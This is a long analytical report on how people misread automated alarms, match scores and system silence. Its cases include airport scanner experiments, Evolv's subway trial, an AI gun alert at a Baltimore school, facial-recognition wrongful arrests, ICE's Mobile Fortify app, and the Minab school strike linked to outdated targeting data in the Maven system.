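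In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (2022), Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger made the bombs harder to see by building them into laptops and other electronic devices. They divided 100 screeners into three groups and analysed the results of 98. One group saw the devices in separate trays and had no automated help. The other two had red frames as automated help, with one group seeing the devices in separate trays and the other seeing them inside packed bags. Each screener judged 384 images, with at most 15 seconds for each. Sixteen images contained a bomb, and the simulated scanner flagged 12 of them, along with 34 harmless images.

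The frames helped screeners find more bombs in trays, but screeners still dismissed 42 percent of the true alarms for bombs in trays and 54 percent for bombs in bags. Together, screeners and the scanner found roughly half of the bombs in trays and about 40 percent of those in bags, whereas the scanner alone flagged 75 percent. Screeners also missed most of the bombs that the scanner did not flag.

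Before the test, these screeners had learned the scanner's hit rate and false alarm rate and had practised on 56 images with feedback, but they still did worse than the scanner. Du and colleagues' drone experiment offers one possible reason, since its participants made the poorest use of much the same two figures. But a predictive value might not have helped much either. Only 12 of the 46 alarms were right, so a screener who believed that most alarms were false was correct. She more likely overestimated how much she could learn by checking the image herself. If she cannot tell a bomb inside a laptop from the laptop's own parts, not seeing one is only weak evidence that the alarm is false.

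Screeners' answers to a trust questionnaire were not clearly related to how often they followed the scanner's alarms, so asking them about trust would not have revealed the problem.

A frame in the wrong place can also mislead. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) studied alarms that marked a harmless object in a bag when a gun or knife was elsewhere in it. They analysed results from 99 of 112 screeners. Some screeners saw only these misplaced alarms, some saw only ordinary false alarms on harmless bags, and the rest saw both. All three groups found at least 90 percent of the bombs, but those who saw misplaced alarms missed more knives than those who saw only ordinary false ones, a gap of about 8 percent.

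Designers of an explosives detector intend its frame to mark a possible explosive and to imply nothing about whether the bag holds a knife. Screeners may have missed the knives because they dealt with the frame and stopped looking, but this is a guess, since the experiment did not track their eyes. Screeners knew that alarms could be misplaced, but not how often.

All three experiments were simulations, and threats were far more common in them than at an airport. Judging by the published rates, about 9 percent of the images in the 2020 experiment contained explosives. Real screeners see explosives less often, so a smaller share of their alarms are correct, and they may well dismiss a larger share of alarms. The 2025 paper also predicts that misplaced alarms will do more harm in real work.

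Newer scanners produce three-dimensional images using computed tomography and should raise fewer false alarms. If one caught 80 percent of explosives and flagged 5 percent of harmless bags at a checkpoint where 1 to 2 percent of images show real or simulated explosives, 14 to 25 percent of its alarms would be correct. That is a large improvement, but still below the 50 percent at which Hügli and colleagues would let screeners use their own judgement. Below that level, they recommend giving screeners clear instructions on how to respond. In its newsletter, CASRA specifies sending every flagged bag for a search. The latest study of automated detection on CASRA's publication list is the 2025 experiment, which simulated the older type of scanner.

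### Evolv in the New York subway

In the summer of 2024, New York City tested weapon scanners at 20 subway stations. The scanners, made by the Massachusetts company Evolv, use low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of objects that people carry. Mayor Eric Adams predicted that every turnstile would eventually be able to identify someone carrying a gun, according to CBS News.

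The police published the results about two months after the trial ended, following repeated requests from City & State (2024), a New York politics magazine. Their 2,749 scans over 30 days produced 118 false alarms and detected 12 knives but no guns.

The police gave a false positive rate of 4.29 percent, which is 118 false alarms divided by all 2,749 scans. An opinion piece published by Roosevelt House, a public policy institute at Hunter College, divided the same 118 false alarms by the 130 total alarms, counting each knife as one alarm, and reported a "false positive rate of 90%". Both calculations are sound. The police figure is close to the false alarm rate, the chance that the scanner flags a harmless rider, while the opinion piece's figure is the chance that an alarm is wrong. The predictive value, the chance that an alarm is right, was about 9 percent for weapons of any kind and zero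 for guns.

The hit rate cannot be calculated from these counts, because nobody knows how many weapons the scanners missed. The police did not report how many riders had refused a search, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*, and a rider with a gun had an obvious reason to refuse. The scanners may therefore have found no guns because they missed them or because none of the riders scanned had one. Adams called the trial "very impressive", according to ArcaMax, and the Legal Aid Society, which had opposed it, later called it "objectively a failure".

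Evolv did not answer ABC News' questions about the trial, so this report takes the company's account from its marketing and its notices to customers. Evolv advertised that people could walk through its scanners without stopping or emptying their pockets. In November 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused the company of deceiving customers with false claims that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings, and be more accurate than metal detectors.

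The FTC's account of one school shows that making a scanner more sensitive can increase false alarms. In October 2022, Evolv's scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50 percent. At a school of 1,000 students, that would mean stopping about 500 every morning. Laptops, binders and water bottles set the scanners off, and most students carry at least one. A false alarm rate measured on people carrying few belongings would therefore be a poor guide to the rate at a school.

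Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting in 2023 to catch more knives. It told customers that the scanners would still miss some knives, that false alarms would rise and that they might need more staff. This description of the trade-off was fair, but it came after schools had signed contracts based on the earlier promises.

Customers might have looked to outside testing for a more neutral view. Evolv promoted a report by a sports security centre as the work of a "fully independent third party". According to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), the FTC's complaint alleges that Evolv helped design the experiment and worked with the centre to remove negative findings. A school official reading the report would have had no way to know about this alleged involvement.

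The FTC made these allegations alongside a proposed settlement, which would bar Evolv from misrepresenting what its scanners can do and let certain schools cancel their contracts.

### Omnilert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting for a ride home after football practice at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. Software from Omnilert, a Virginia company, scanned the school's camera footage and flagged the bag as a possible gun.

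Omnilert told The Baltimore Banner that its own monitoring team looked at the image, thought it closely resembled a gun and forwarded it to the school system's safety team. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times of what followed. The alert went out for review at 7:04 pm. By 7:06 pm, two school safety officials and a school safety specialist from the county police had examined and cancelled it. At 7:17 pm the principal, Kate Smith, reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct. Officers arrived at 7:23 pm, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

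Officers pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. Body-camera footage described in WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* shows that some of the officers then looked at the picture from the alert and decided it looked more like a bag.

The people who received the alert understood it differently. The safety team treated it as an image to check, which took about two minutes. Smith also received it and told parents that administrators had learned that someone on campus might have a weapon. A school spokesperson said Smith did not know the alert had been canceled. The arriving officers received a report of a person with a weapon, and could easily have missed that it began with software flagging a possible weapon in an image.

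The school system says that principals receive these alerts "for awareness purposes" and that only the safety team decides whether to call the police. That division of work is reasonable, but a principal who reads that there may be a gun outside her school will want to act. The school system says that staff also receive cancellations. Smith either did not receive this one or did not notice it, and the published timeline does not show which.

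Omnilert expressed regret but said its system had worked as intended. Its spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen was holding it, and said the image still looked like a gun to most people. Allen, who saw the image, said it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert declined to publish it, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders cannot check either description. The superintendent of schools, Myriam Rogers, also defended the system, saying its purpose was to raise an alert for people to check. She was right in that narrow sense, but Leveson's point about software that meets its specification applies here too. The specification covered the alert and its review, but Allen was in danger because of who else received the alert.

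Charles County, another Maryland school district, uses the same software but sends alerts only to its security team. Its security director, Jason Stoddard, told The Baltimore Banner that "principals are not security experts" and that the district had not had any false positives. One district's record is weak evidence, especially since Charles County is smaller than Baltimore County. Still, sending alerts only to the security team would probably have prevented the search at Kenwood without any change to the software.

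Baltimore County chose to remind staff of the procedures in their annual safety training. According to Bureau of AI's blog post *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*, the state's education inspector general later found no bias in the system but faulted the school's delegation of authority, and apparently nobody had trained the principal on the tool. In November 2026, Allen and three other students sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*).

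Human review does not always catch a false alarm. At a middle school in Florida, software from another company, ZeroEyes, flagged a student's clarinet as a gun. ZeroEyes has its own analysts confirm each alert before anyone contacts the school or the police, but the school still went into lockdown. Jacobs notes in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the company has published little about its accuracy or false alarms. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) found little or no empirical evidence that such systems have prevented shootings in real schools. Without a published predictive value, a principal who receives an alert cannot tell how likely it is to show a real gun.

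## Face recognition results at the border and in policing

The software at Kenwood flagged an object in a picture, whereas a face recognition result gives a police officer a name and a photograph, often with a number. The extra detail makes the result look like an identification, but the software has found only that two pictures are similar, and the person named may live hundreds of miles from the crime.

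### What a similarity score measures

According to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), the software converts each photograph of a face into a set of numbers called a template, then compares two templates and computes a similarity score. Two photographs of the same person usually score higher than photographs of two different people, but the scores can overlap because people age and some strangers look alike. The false match rate, a type of false alarm rate, is the share of comparisons between different people that score above the system's threshold for a match.

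A face recognition score is not the probability that two photographs show the same person, partly because each builder uses its own scale. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) used a research system that counts 0.4 or more as a match. Of the 78 pairs of faces in the study, those showing the same person scored between 0.42 and 0.84, and those showing different people all scored below 0.42. A user who read 0.42 as a 42 percent chance would have doubted a correct match. Police software may show the score as a percentage, such as "Match 96.03%", or as a whole number out of an unknown total, according to an expert's statement published by NACDL (2019), the US association of criminal defence lawyers. The percentage is probably riskier, because it seems to need no explanation.

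The other reason is the base rate, which affects a match as it affects an alarm. The same score can be good evidence at a passport gate and poor evidence in a detective's search, because nearly everyone who presents a passport is its rightful holder, while nearly everyone in a police database is innocent of the particular robbery under investigation. Even a middling score at the gate probably belongs to an honest traveller.

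### One comparison or ten million

A passport gate performs a one-to-one check, comparing the traveller's face with the photograph in her passport. A false match lets an impostor through. If the system fails to recognise an honest traveller, she has to see an officer. A police search compares one image with a gallery of photographs, and a false match gives the police an innocent person's name. An officer who photographs someone with a phone is usually running a gallery search, though it may feel like checking a passport.

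Modern algorithms are very accurate on good images. According to Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, they can miss fewer than 1 percent of true matches while wrongly matching fewer than one in a million pairs of different people. Suppose, in an invented case, that a detective searches a gallery of 10 million people with a false match rate of 1 in 1,000,000. The expected number of false candidates is:

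10,000,000 × (1 ÷ 1,000,000) = 10

If the robber is in the gallery and the system finds him, the detective has about 11 candidates, of whom one is right. If the robber is not in the gallery, all of them are wrong.

The example assumes that the gallery holds one photograph of each person, and that the system compares the image with all of them and returns everyone who scores above the threshold. It also assumes that the error rate from the builder's tests holds for the detective's image, which may be a blurry frame from a shop camera. And it treats every stranger as equally likely to match, although people of the same sex, age group and race as the robber are more likely to match than others. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) note in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* that the number of such people in the gallery matters more than its total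 size.

The system would need a false match rate of one in ten trillion to produce one false candidate in a million searches, instead of ten in every search. Searches therefore need higher thresholds than passport gates.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's software to search 25,000 arrest photographs for the faces of all 535 members of Congress, and got false matches for 28 of them. The Security Industry Association's *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns* (2021) objected that the ACLU had set the "confidence level" at only 80 percent, which returns more candidates for a person to review. The objection is fair, but a user who took the setting for an 80 percent chance of identity would have expected at least 22 of the 28 matches to be right, and all were wrong. The test involved about 13 million comparisons, so if each of the 28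 politicians matched one photograph, the software was wrong only about once in 480,000 comparisons.

Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* says that Western Australia's police reported 209 alerts, eight of them incorrect, after scanning more than 905,000 passing faces in a 2026 trial. If the police caught all the errors, about 96 percent of the alerts were right. *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* (Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher, 2025) reports that an independent review of the London police's live trials could confirm only eight of 42 matches. An officer who is told only that the system has found a match cannot tell how reliable that match is likely to be.

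### Lists that always contain a name

Many police systems return a list of the gallery's closest faces, ranked by score. If the fielding organisation sets the system to return the top ten, it returns ten people even when the image shows a tourist whom no police force has ever photographed. First place means only that this person resembles the image more than anyone else in the gallery does. Some systems also apply a threshold and can return an empty list, from which the detective learns that nobody looked similar enough.

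Agencies choose how long the candidate list is. The New York police's system produced 200 or more candidates, according to an expert's statement from NACDL. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) explains in a test report that in Britain, searches from crime-scene images and from officers' phones both return a candidate list.

Police forces have a reason to prefer low thresholds. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* draws on documents, obtained by Liberty Investigates, that describe a brief increase in one system's threshold. The increase greatly reduced racial, age and gender bias, but forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit. The Home Office said that the bias arose only in limited circumstances, and it is developing a replacement. The forces were not necessarily being careless, since a detective with no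 other leads may want a long list of weak candidates, but those who read the results need to know that the list includes weak matches by design.

Builders of face recognition systems rely on people to check the results. In a position paper, IDEMIA (2025), a French company that sells face recognition to police forces, says that the system lists possible matches and a forensic examiner evaluates them. This division of work is sound only if the examiner can tell the right face from its closest look-alikes.

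### How well people judge the candidates

The best-known test of how accurately people review face recognition results took place at the Australian Passport Office, which searches its database for people applying under a second name. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, showed participants an applicant's photograph above eight faces that commercial software had picked from more than a million passport photographs. In half the lists, one of the eight was an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick it out or say it was absent.

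The 24 passport staff who checked such lists in their daily work were right 48.1 percent of the time, compared with 47.6 percent for a group of 48 students and members of the public. Answering "absent" every time would have scored 50 percent without catching any fraud. Seven specialist examiners did much better, at 69.1 percent. Longer service was not associated with higher accuracy.

Matching faces had appeared in half of the lists, whereas real fraud is rare. White and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. They suspect that staff would find a smaller share of the matching faces at that rate, as screeners find a smaller share of weapons when weapons are rare.

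Software has improved greatly since then, but that may have made the examiner's job harder, because a better algorithm searching a larger gallery returns wrong faces that look more like the right one. Argueta and colleagues cite an experiment in which examiners did worse with candidate lists from a newer matcher than with lists from an older one.

Edakoth and colleagues measured a related effect in research funded by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). They showed each of 801 untrained volunteers 12 pairs of photographs. Nine pairs were of different people whom four commercial algorithms would wrongly match, and three were of the same person. Volunteers accepted 8.5 percent of the false matches as the same person when the algorithms' thresholds gave a false match rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and 21 percent when the rate was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. They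 also recognised only 67 percent of the true matches.

The stricter setting still lets fewer errors through overall. Going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 removes 99 percent of the false matches, while the share of the remaining ones that reviewers accept grows about two and a half times. An agency may wrongly expect its reviewers to catch the same share of errors as before. In the strictest range, the volunteers' error rate also varied nearly twofold among the four algorithms, although the algorithms were about equally accurate. A buyer who looks only at the builder's test scores would miss this difference.

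### How the algorithm's verdict affects the reviewer

Neither experiment showed participants what the algorithm had concluded. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested the effect of showing people a verdict. They ran the study at the Maryland Test Facility, where DHS evaluates biometric systems. They recruited 376 volunteers, analysed the answers of 343, and had each of them judge 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw only the faces. The others also saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", that supposedly came from a computer or from another human. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the labels gave no information about the correct answer.

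| Label on the pair | Different people judged to be the same | Same person judged to be the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The label changed how much resemblance people required before they answered "same", but it did not make them worse at seeing differences between faces. The computer's label and the human's had the same effect, although volunteers were more likely to say that they distrusted other people's judgement. The effect was fairly small, and most people who were wrongly told that two strangers were the same person still disagreed. But a second check influenced by the first verdict is not independent, and an agency that treats it as independent will overestimate its safety.

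The effect grows when the faces are harder to compare. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), at the same facility, found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that the algorithm's verdict had more influence when the faces were masked. Police often have poor images, so the influence could well be stronger in their work than in a laboratory with clear photographs.

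Hua and colleagues added time pressure and a more realistic algorithm. Their 129 participants saw each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds, gave an answer, saw the algorithm's verdict and could then change their minds. They knew the algorithm was right 92.3 percent of the time. Its advice improved their answers, most under the greatest time pressure, but on average they remained less accurate than the algorithm alone. When the algorithm was wrong, its advice made them less accurate at every time limit. They therefore relied on it too little in some cases and too much in others. An earlier version of the experiment with easier faces showed the same pattern, but the differences were not statistically significant.

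NIST, the US standards agency, found that combining the judgements of forensic examiners and algorithms gave the best accuracy. Howard and colleagues point out that such gains are possible when the two judge separately and a third party combines the results. A person asked to approve a match on a screen is not judging separately from the algorithm.

Police software can also show a confidence score and a candidate's history. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) had 149 people play the part of examiners. In one task, participants compared an image of a robber with three innocent men. The researchers had randomly assigned the men confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the man with the 98 score as looking most like the robber, at an average of 4.21 out of 7, compared with 3.20 for the man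 with the 84 score. However, the scores did not affect which man they chose.

More worryingly, 110 of the 149 participants chose somebody, although all three men were innocent and "none of them" was an available answer. The high scores for all three men may have led participants to think one of them had to be guilty, but the experiment had no version without scores to test this. In the other task, an invented criminal record did affect the choice. Of the participants who picked someone, 51 percent picked the man with the record.

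These participants were untrained, and only 21 passed the attention check. The faces were white in the first task and Black in the second, so the experiment cannot show that a criminal record is more misleading than a score. The results still give some reason to worry about candidate lists that display both.

### From a lead to an arrest

In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man whom face recognition had wrongly linked to a crime. The police later blamed the error on a poor-quality surveillance image. Argueta and colleagues recount that the Michigan State Police ran the search and received 243 candidates, from whom an examiner chose the one ranked ninth. The result was supposed to be only an investigative lead. A witness then picked Williams's picture from a photo lineup.

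A lineup built from a face recognition search is a weak test of the result, although detectives may see it as independent confirmation. The software has already searched a huge gallery for someone who looks like the culprit. The other five pictures usually show people chosen to resemble the suspect, so the suspect may well look more like the culprit than they do. A witness who picks the closest face is then partly repeating the software's comparison.

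Argueta and colleagues tested how gallery size affects eyewitness errors. Each lineup contained the best false match from a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 photographs, along with the same five other faces. Larger galleries made witnesses more likely to choose the innocent person and more confident in the mistake. The experiment used only photographs of African-American men, and its largest gallery was far smaller than police galleries, which can hold tens of millions of images or more. If the trend continues at that scale, a witness's confidence is least reassuring in the large searches that police now run.

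In real cases, a lineup identification can also lead to an arrest despite facts that should have prevented it. A robbery victim picked Porcha Woodruff from a lineup that used an old driver's licence photograph. She was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim's description of the culprit did not mention a pregnancy. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that 15 police departments in 12 US states had arrested people after face recognition matches without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. The ACLU has counted at least 15 people wrongly arrested since 2019 after bad matches, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). Nobody knows how many cases never became public, or how many searches led police to the right person, so the count cannot be used to estimate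 how often a match leads to a wrongful arrest.

Two of the 15 cases involved the sheriff's office in Jacksonville, Florida. Investigators looking for a man who had sold a stolen car got an "85 percent match" with Jalil Richardson. He lived 400 miles away in North Carolina, and time cards showed he had been at work during the sale. He spent 86 days in custody. Reason could identify only one other investigative step, a photo lineup that police showed to the buyer and his brother.

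The sheriff's office replied that face recognition was one tool among many and that it was wrong to assume it had decided Richardson's arrest. Asked about the other case, Robert Dillon's, Sheriff T.K. Waters said he would probably kick an officer out of his office for offering a face recognition hit as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. If the lineup was the only other evidence against Richardson, the investigation followed Waters's rule in form only.

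Another Jacksonville arrest shows that a correct match can still lead police to the wrong person. Deputies posing online as a child received photographs from a man who wanted to meet her. They used face recognition to identify the man pictured as a supermarket manager, whom The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) calls Nick. The photographs did show Nick, but an impersonator had taken them from the internet. A more accurate algorithm would not have helped, because the deputies' mistake was to assume that the man in the photographs had sent them. Nick's case fits the argument in Guariglia's *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (2025) that the technology is too dangerous in police hands even when it is accurate, though an ordinary check of who controlled the account might have cleared him.

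Police in Fargo, North Dakota, used face recognition on surveillance video to link Angela Lipps to a bank fraud. She lived in Tennessee and said she had never been to North Dakota. According to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*, the officer in charge appears to have checked the match only against her driver's licence photograph and social media accounts. Those sources could confirm that she resembled the woman in the video, but the software had already found that resemblance. Her bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, but nobody obtained them until she had spent months in jail. Fargo's police chief referred to "gaps in the reporting" and said his department did not have face recognition but could draw on federal systems. If so, the people reading the result were a step further from anyone who understood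 the search.

In Reno, Nevada, a casino's facial recognition system matched Jason Killinger to a man it had banned, reportedly with "100 percent" certainty. Killinger was carrying several identity documents in his own name, but the police officer suspected that he had an accomplice at the state's motor vehicle department. The officer phoned his supervisor, who told him to make the arrest so that fingerprints could settle the question, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. In a 2026 deposition, the officer accepted responsibility and said that the arrest should never have happened without corroboration. City lawyers said the casino's software had been considered "so reliable" that officers asked the casino to help identify suspects.

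### Mobile Fortify

Officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and search government records for their faces. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* reports, citing a DHS inventory, that the Japanese company NEC supplies the matching software. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) runs the matching systems, and ICE says that it neither owns nor operates the underlying models. In this report's terms, NEC is the builder, CBP the integrator and ICE the fielding organisation. The officer using the app is therefore two organisations away from the people who understand its match scores.

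The main dispute is over what a match means to that officer. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in 2025 that ICE officials had told the committee that a match was a "definitive" determination of a person's status, and that an officer could give it more weight than a birth certificate. But DHS's published position, as La Nación reports in *El nuevo método del ICE para identificar migrantes*, is that the results are advisory and never the sole or main basis for enforcement, and that officers must confirm them through other information.

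Both accounts could be accurate if practice differs from the written policy. Thompson opposes the programme and was relaying what others had said, while DHS was describing how officers are supposed to act. Records of what officers did when a match conflicted with someone's documents would be much better evidence than either statement. During an operation in Florida, one officer told a reporter that if someone had been arrested before and ICE had the photograph, "we'll get a hit", according to The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology*. He was assuming that the app would find anyone whose photograph ICE had, which is a separate question from whether its matches are correct.

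Officials said that ICE had used the app more than 100,000 times and that the app had reduced detentions of people with legal status. The reduction is plausible because a correct match can clear someone quickly, but the officials did not say how many matches had been wrong. The state of Illinois and the city of Chicago have sued DHS over the app. Dnews reports in *Πώς η ICE συλλαμβάνει κόσμο με αναγνώριση προσώπου στο κινητό* that Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU argues ICE uses the app in the conditions that produce the most false matches. Poor light and people turning away would make matching faces harder for any algorithm.

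ICE also plans to give local police an app, believed to be a version of Mobile Fortify. It could reach officers in more than 1,000 agencies and would search subsets of a collection of more than 250 million visa and DHS records. At the false match rate in the detective's example, searching all 250 million would produce about 250 false candidates. The system would therefore need a far stricter threshold or a much smaller gallery.

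According to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*, the app would either tell the police officer not to detain the person under ICE's authority or give a reference code for getting more information from ICE. The officer would not see a list of candidates. The code has an advantage over a name with a percentage, because the officer has to take another step before learning what the match means. But the officer could also take the code as a sign that the person is in the country illegally, and would have no score or second photograph to suggest otherwise.

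### Whether a written caveat helps

Agencies and builders largely agree that a match is a lead and that a person must verify it. This caveat correctly describes what a match means, but it is harder to establish whether it changes what officers do, because when an officer heeds it and drops a weak lead, there is no arrest or news coverage.

The closest experimental evidence comes from a study by Fysh and Bindemann that Hua and colleagues describe. Participants compared faces shown beside an algorithm's labels, some of which were wrong. They tended to follow the labels even when told to ignore them. A warning to police is milder, since officers are told to check the match, not disregard it. The result still suggests that people cannot simply set aside an algorithm's answer once they have seen it.

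According to a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, the police department's policy in Florence, Kentucky, allowed face recognition to supply leads but not to establish identity. A detective allegedly relied on a match alone to arrest him for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let the suit proceed and held that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). If the allegations are true, the policy correctly treated a match as only a lead, and the detective ignored the policy.

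A caveat also leaves the officer to decide what counts as verification. Richardson's lineup and the comparison with Lipps's licence photograph could both count as further investigation, but each mostly repeated the finding that one face looked like another. An officer could therefore follow the caveat's wording and still have no evidence beyond that resemblance.

Rules about the next step are more promising. Detroit's 2024 settlement with Williams requires police to have evidence independent of the software before they seek an arrest warrant, according to Eurasia Review. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 forbids police from holding a lineup after a face recognition search unless other evidence points to the suspect. Argueta and colleagues think such a law might have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests. That seems right for cases like Richardson's, in which the lineup was the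 only support for the match. But such a law would not have required the deputies in Nick's case to find out who had sent the photographs, because they never needed a lineup.

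## What users take a system's silence to mean

A red box or an "85 percent match" gives users something to question. When no warning appears, they often conclude that the system checked the case and found nothing wrong, but it may have missed a threat or never checked the case.

At the checkpoint, a screen without a box may mean that the bag is harmless, that it holds a knife that scored just under 0.3, or that the detection software was off. In one of the set-ups that Hügli and colleagues simulated, the software would be off for most bags. The share of threats that a check catches is its hit rate multiplied by its coverage, the share of cases it examines.

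Suppose a military target list has 1,000 entries, 10 of which are civilian sites listed by mistake. A check flags 8 in 10 of the mistakes among the entries it examines and never flags a correct entry.

| Entries that the check examines | Mistakes flagged | Mistakes left | Chance that an unflagged entry is a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | 2 | 1 in 496 |
| Half | 4 | 6 | 1 in 166 |
| None | 0 | 10 | 1 in 100 |

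A planner looking at one unflagged entry sees the same screen in all three situations. But if she can see the whole list and believes a good check is running, 1,000 old records without a single warning should make her suspicious.

### Why designers rarely foresee it

A screener who acts on an alarm usually finds out whether it was right, but one who relies on silence rarely learns whether the system missed something. She may also have good reason to trust alarms and silence differently, since a higher alarm threshold makes an alarm more believable and silence less believable.

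Designers write down the conditions that set off an alarm, and they can show the alarm to a trial user and ask what she thinks it means. They have no similar list of the conditions under which the system stays silent. Users may assume the system runs checks that nobody built, and a designer who knows that the software never compares the dates of two records may not think to tell them. Users are also unlikely to complain about a missing warning until something has gone wrong.

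Even in hindsight, it can be hard to tell whether a system missed a threat or never checked for one. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait had been sheltering in bunkers since 7 am. At about 9:38 an "all clear" came over a loudspeaker, and they took off their helmets and protective gear. About 20 minutes later an Iranian drone hit their command post and killed six of them. According to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), an Army review found that radar had not detected the drone and that no alarm had sounded.

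In the Army's account, the defences missed the drone. The Army says that its bases in Kuwait had layered defences, and CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* quotes its finding that allied forces intercepted most of the Iranian attacks. But soldiers told the investigators that they had asked for a counter-drone system and not received one, according to WSOC-TV's *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'*. The nearest Patriot battery was more than ten miles away and ill-equipped to shoot down such drones. If no sensor covering the port could detect this kind of drone, the silence after the announcement was closer to "never checked" than to a miss. Some soldiers already doubted the port's defences, so the silence probably did not reassure everyone.

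### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The United States at first denied striking the area, and President Trump blamed Iran. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry then found the United States responsible, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).

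Counts of the dead differ, but in all of them most were children. WBOI's broadcast cites the news outlet Drop Site News, which counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* puts the toll at more than 150, at least 123 of them children. Military Times gives at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials, and Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* gives at least 175.

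The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had once been inside the compound, but a wall went up between the two between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Military Times. The school later had its own entrance, a playground and a website, but the American military's target records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

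At least one American analyst had noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Nobody had linked that tool to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Reviewers looked at the building several times, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years behind schedule. The analyst could reasonably have thought that recording the changes amounted to a warning, but the planners saw only a target record that nobody seemed to have questioned.

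The New York Times also reported that the imagery was seven years old, according to The Decoder. If Amnesty dated the wall correctly, a picture from about 2019 should already have shown it, so the picture's age cannot fully explain the mistake. Someone could also have looked at a fairly clear image and relied on the old label to interpret it.

### What staff expected of Maven

The planners were using the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said Maven also identified the best-placed unit to strike a target and proposed how to carry out the attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, ranked targets and drafted legal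 justifications within Maven, according to Military Times.

Published accounts do not establish whether Maven proposed the school as a target. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But the former officials interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) thought the compound had probably come from a list that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had built up over decades. If so, Maven may only have ranked and passed along an entry that people had made years earlier.

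Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry in September 2026. According to Hindustan Times's summary of that report, officials involved in the inquiry said some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

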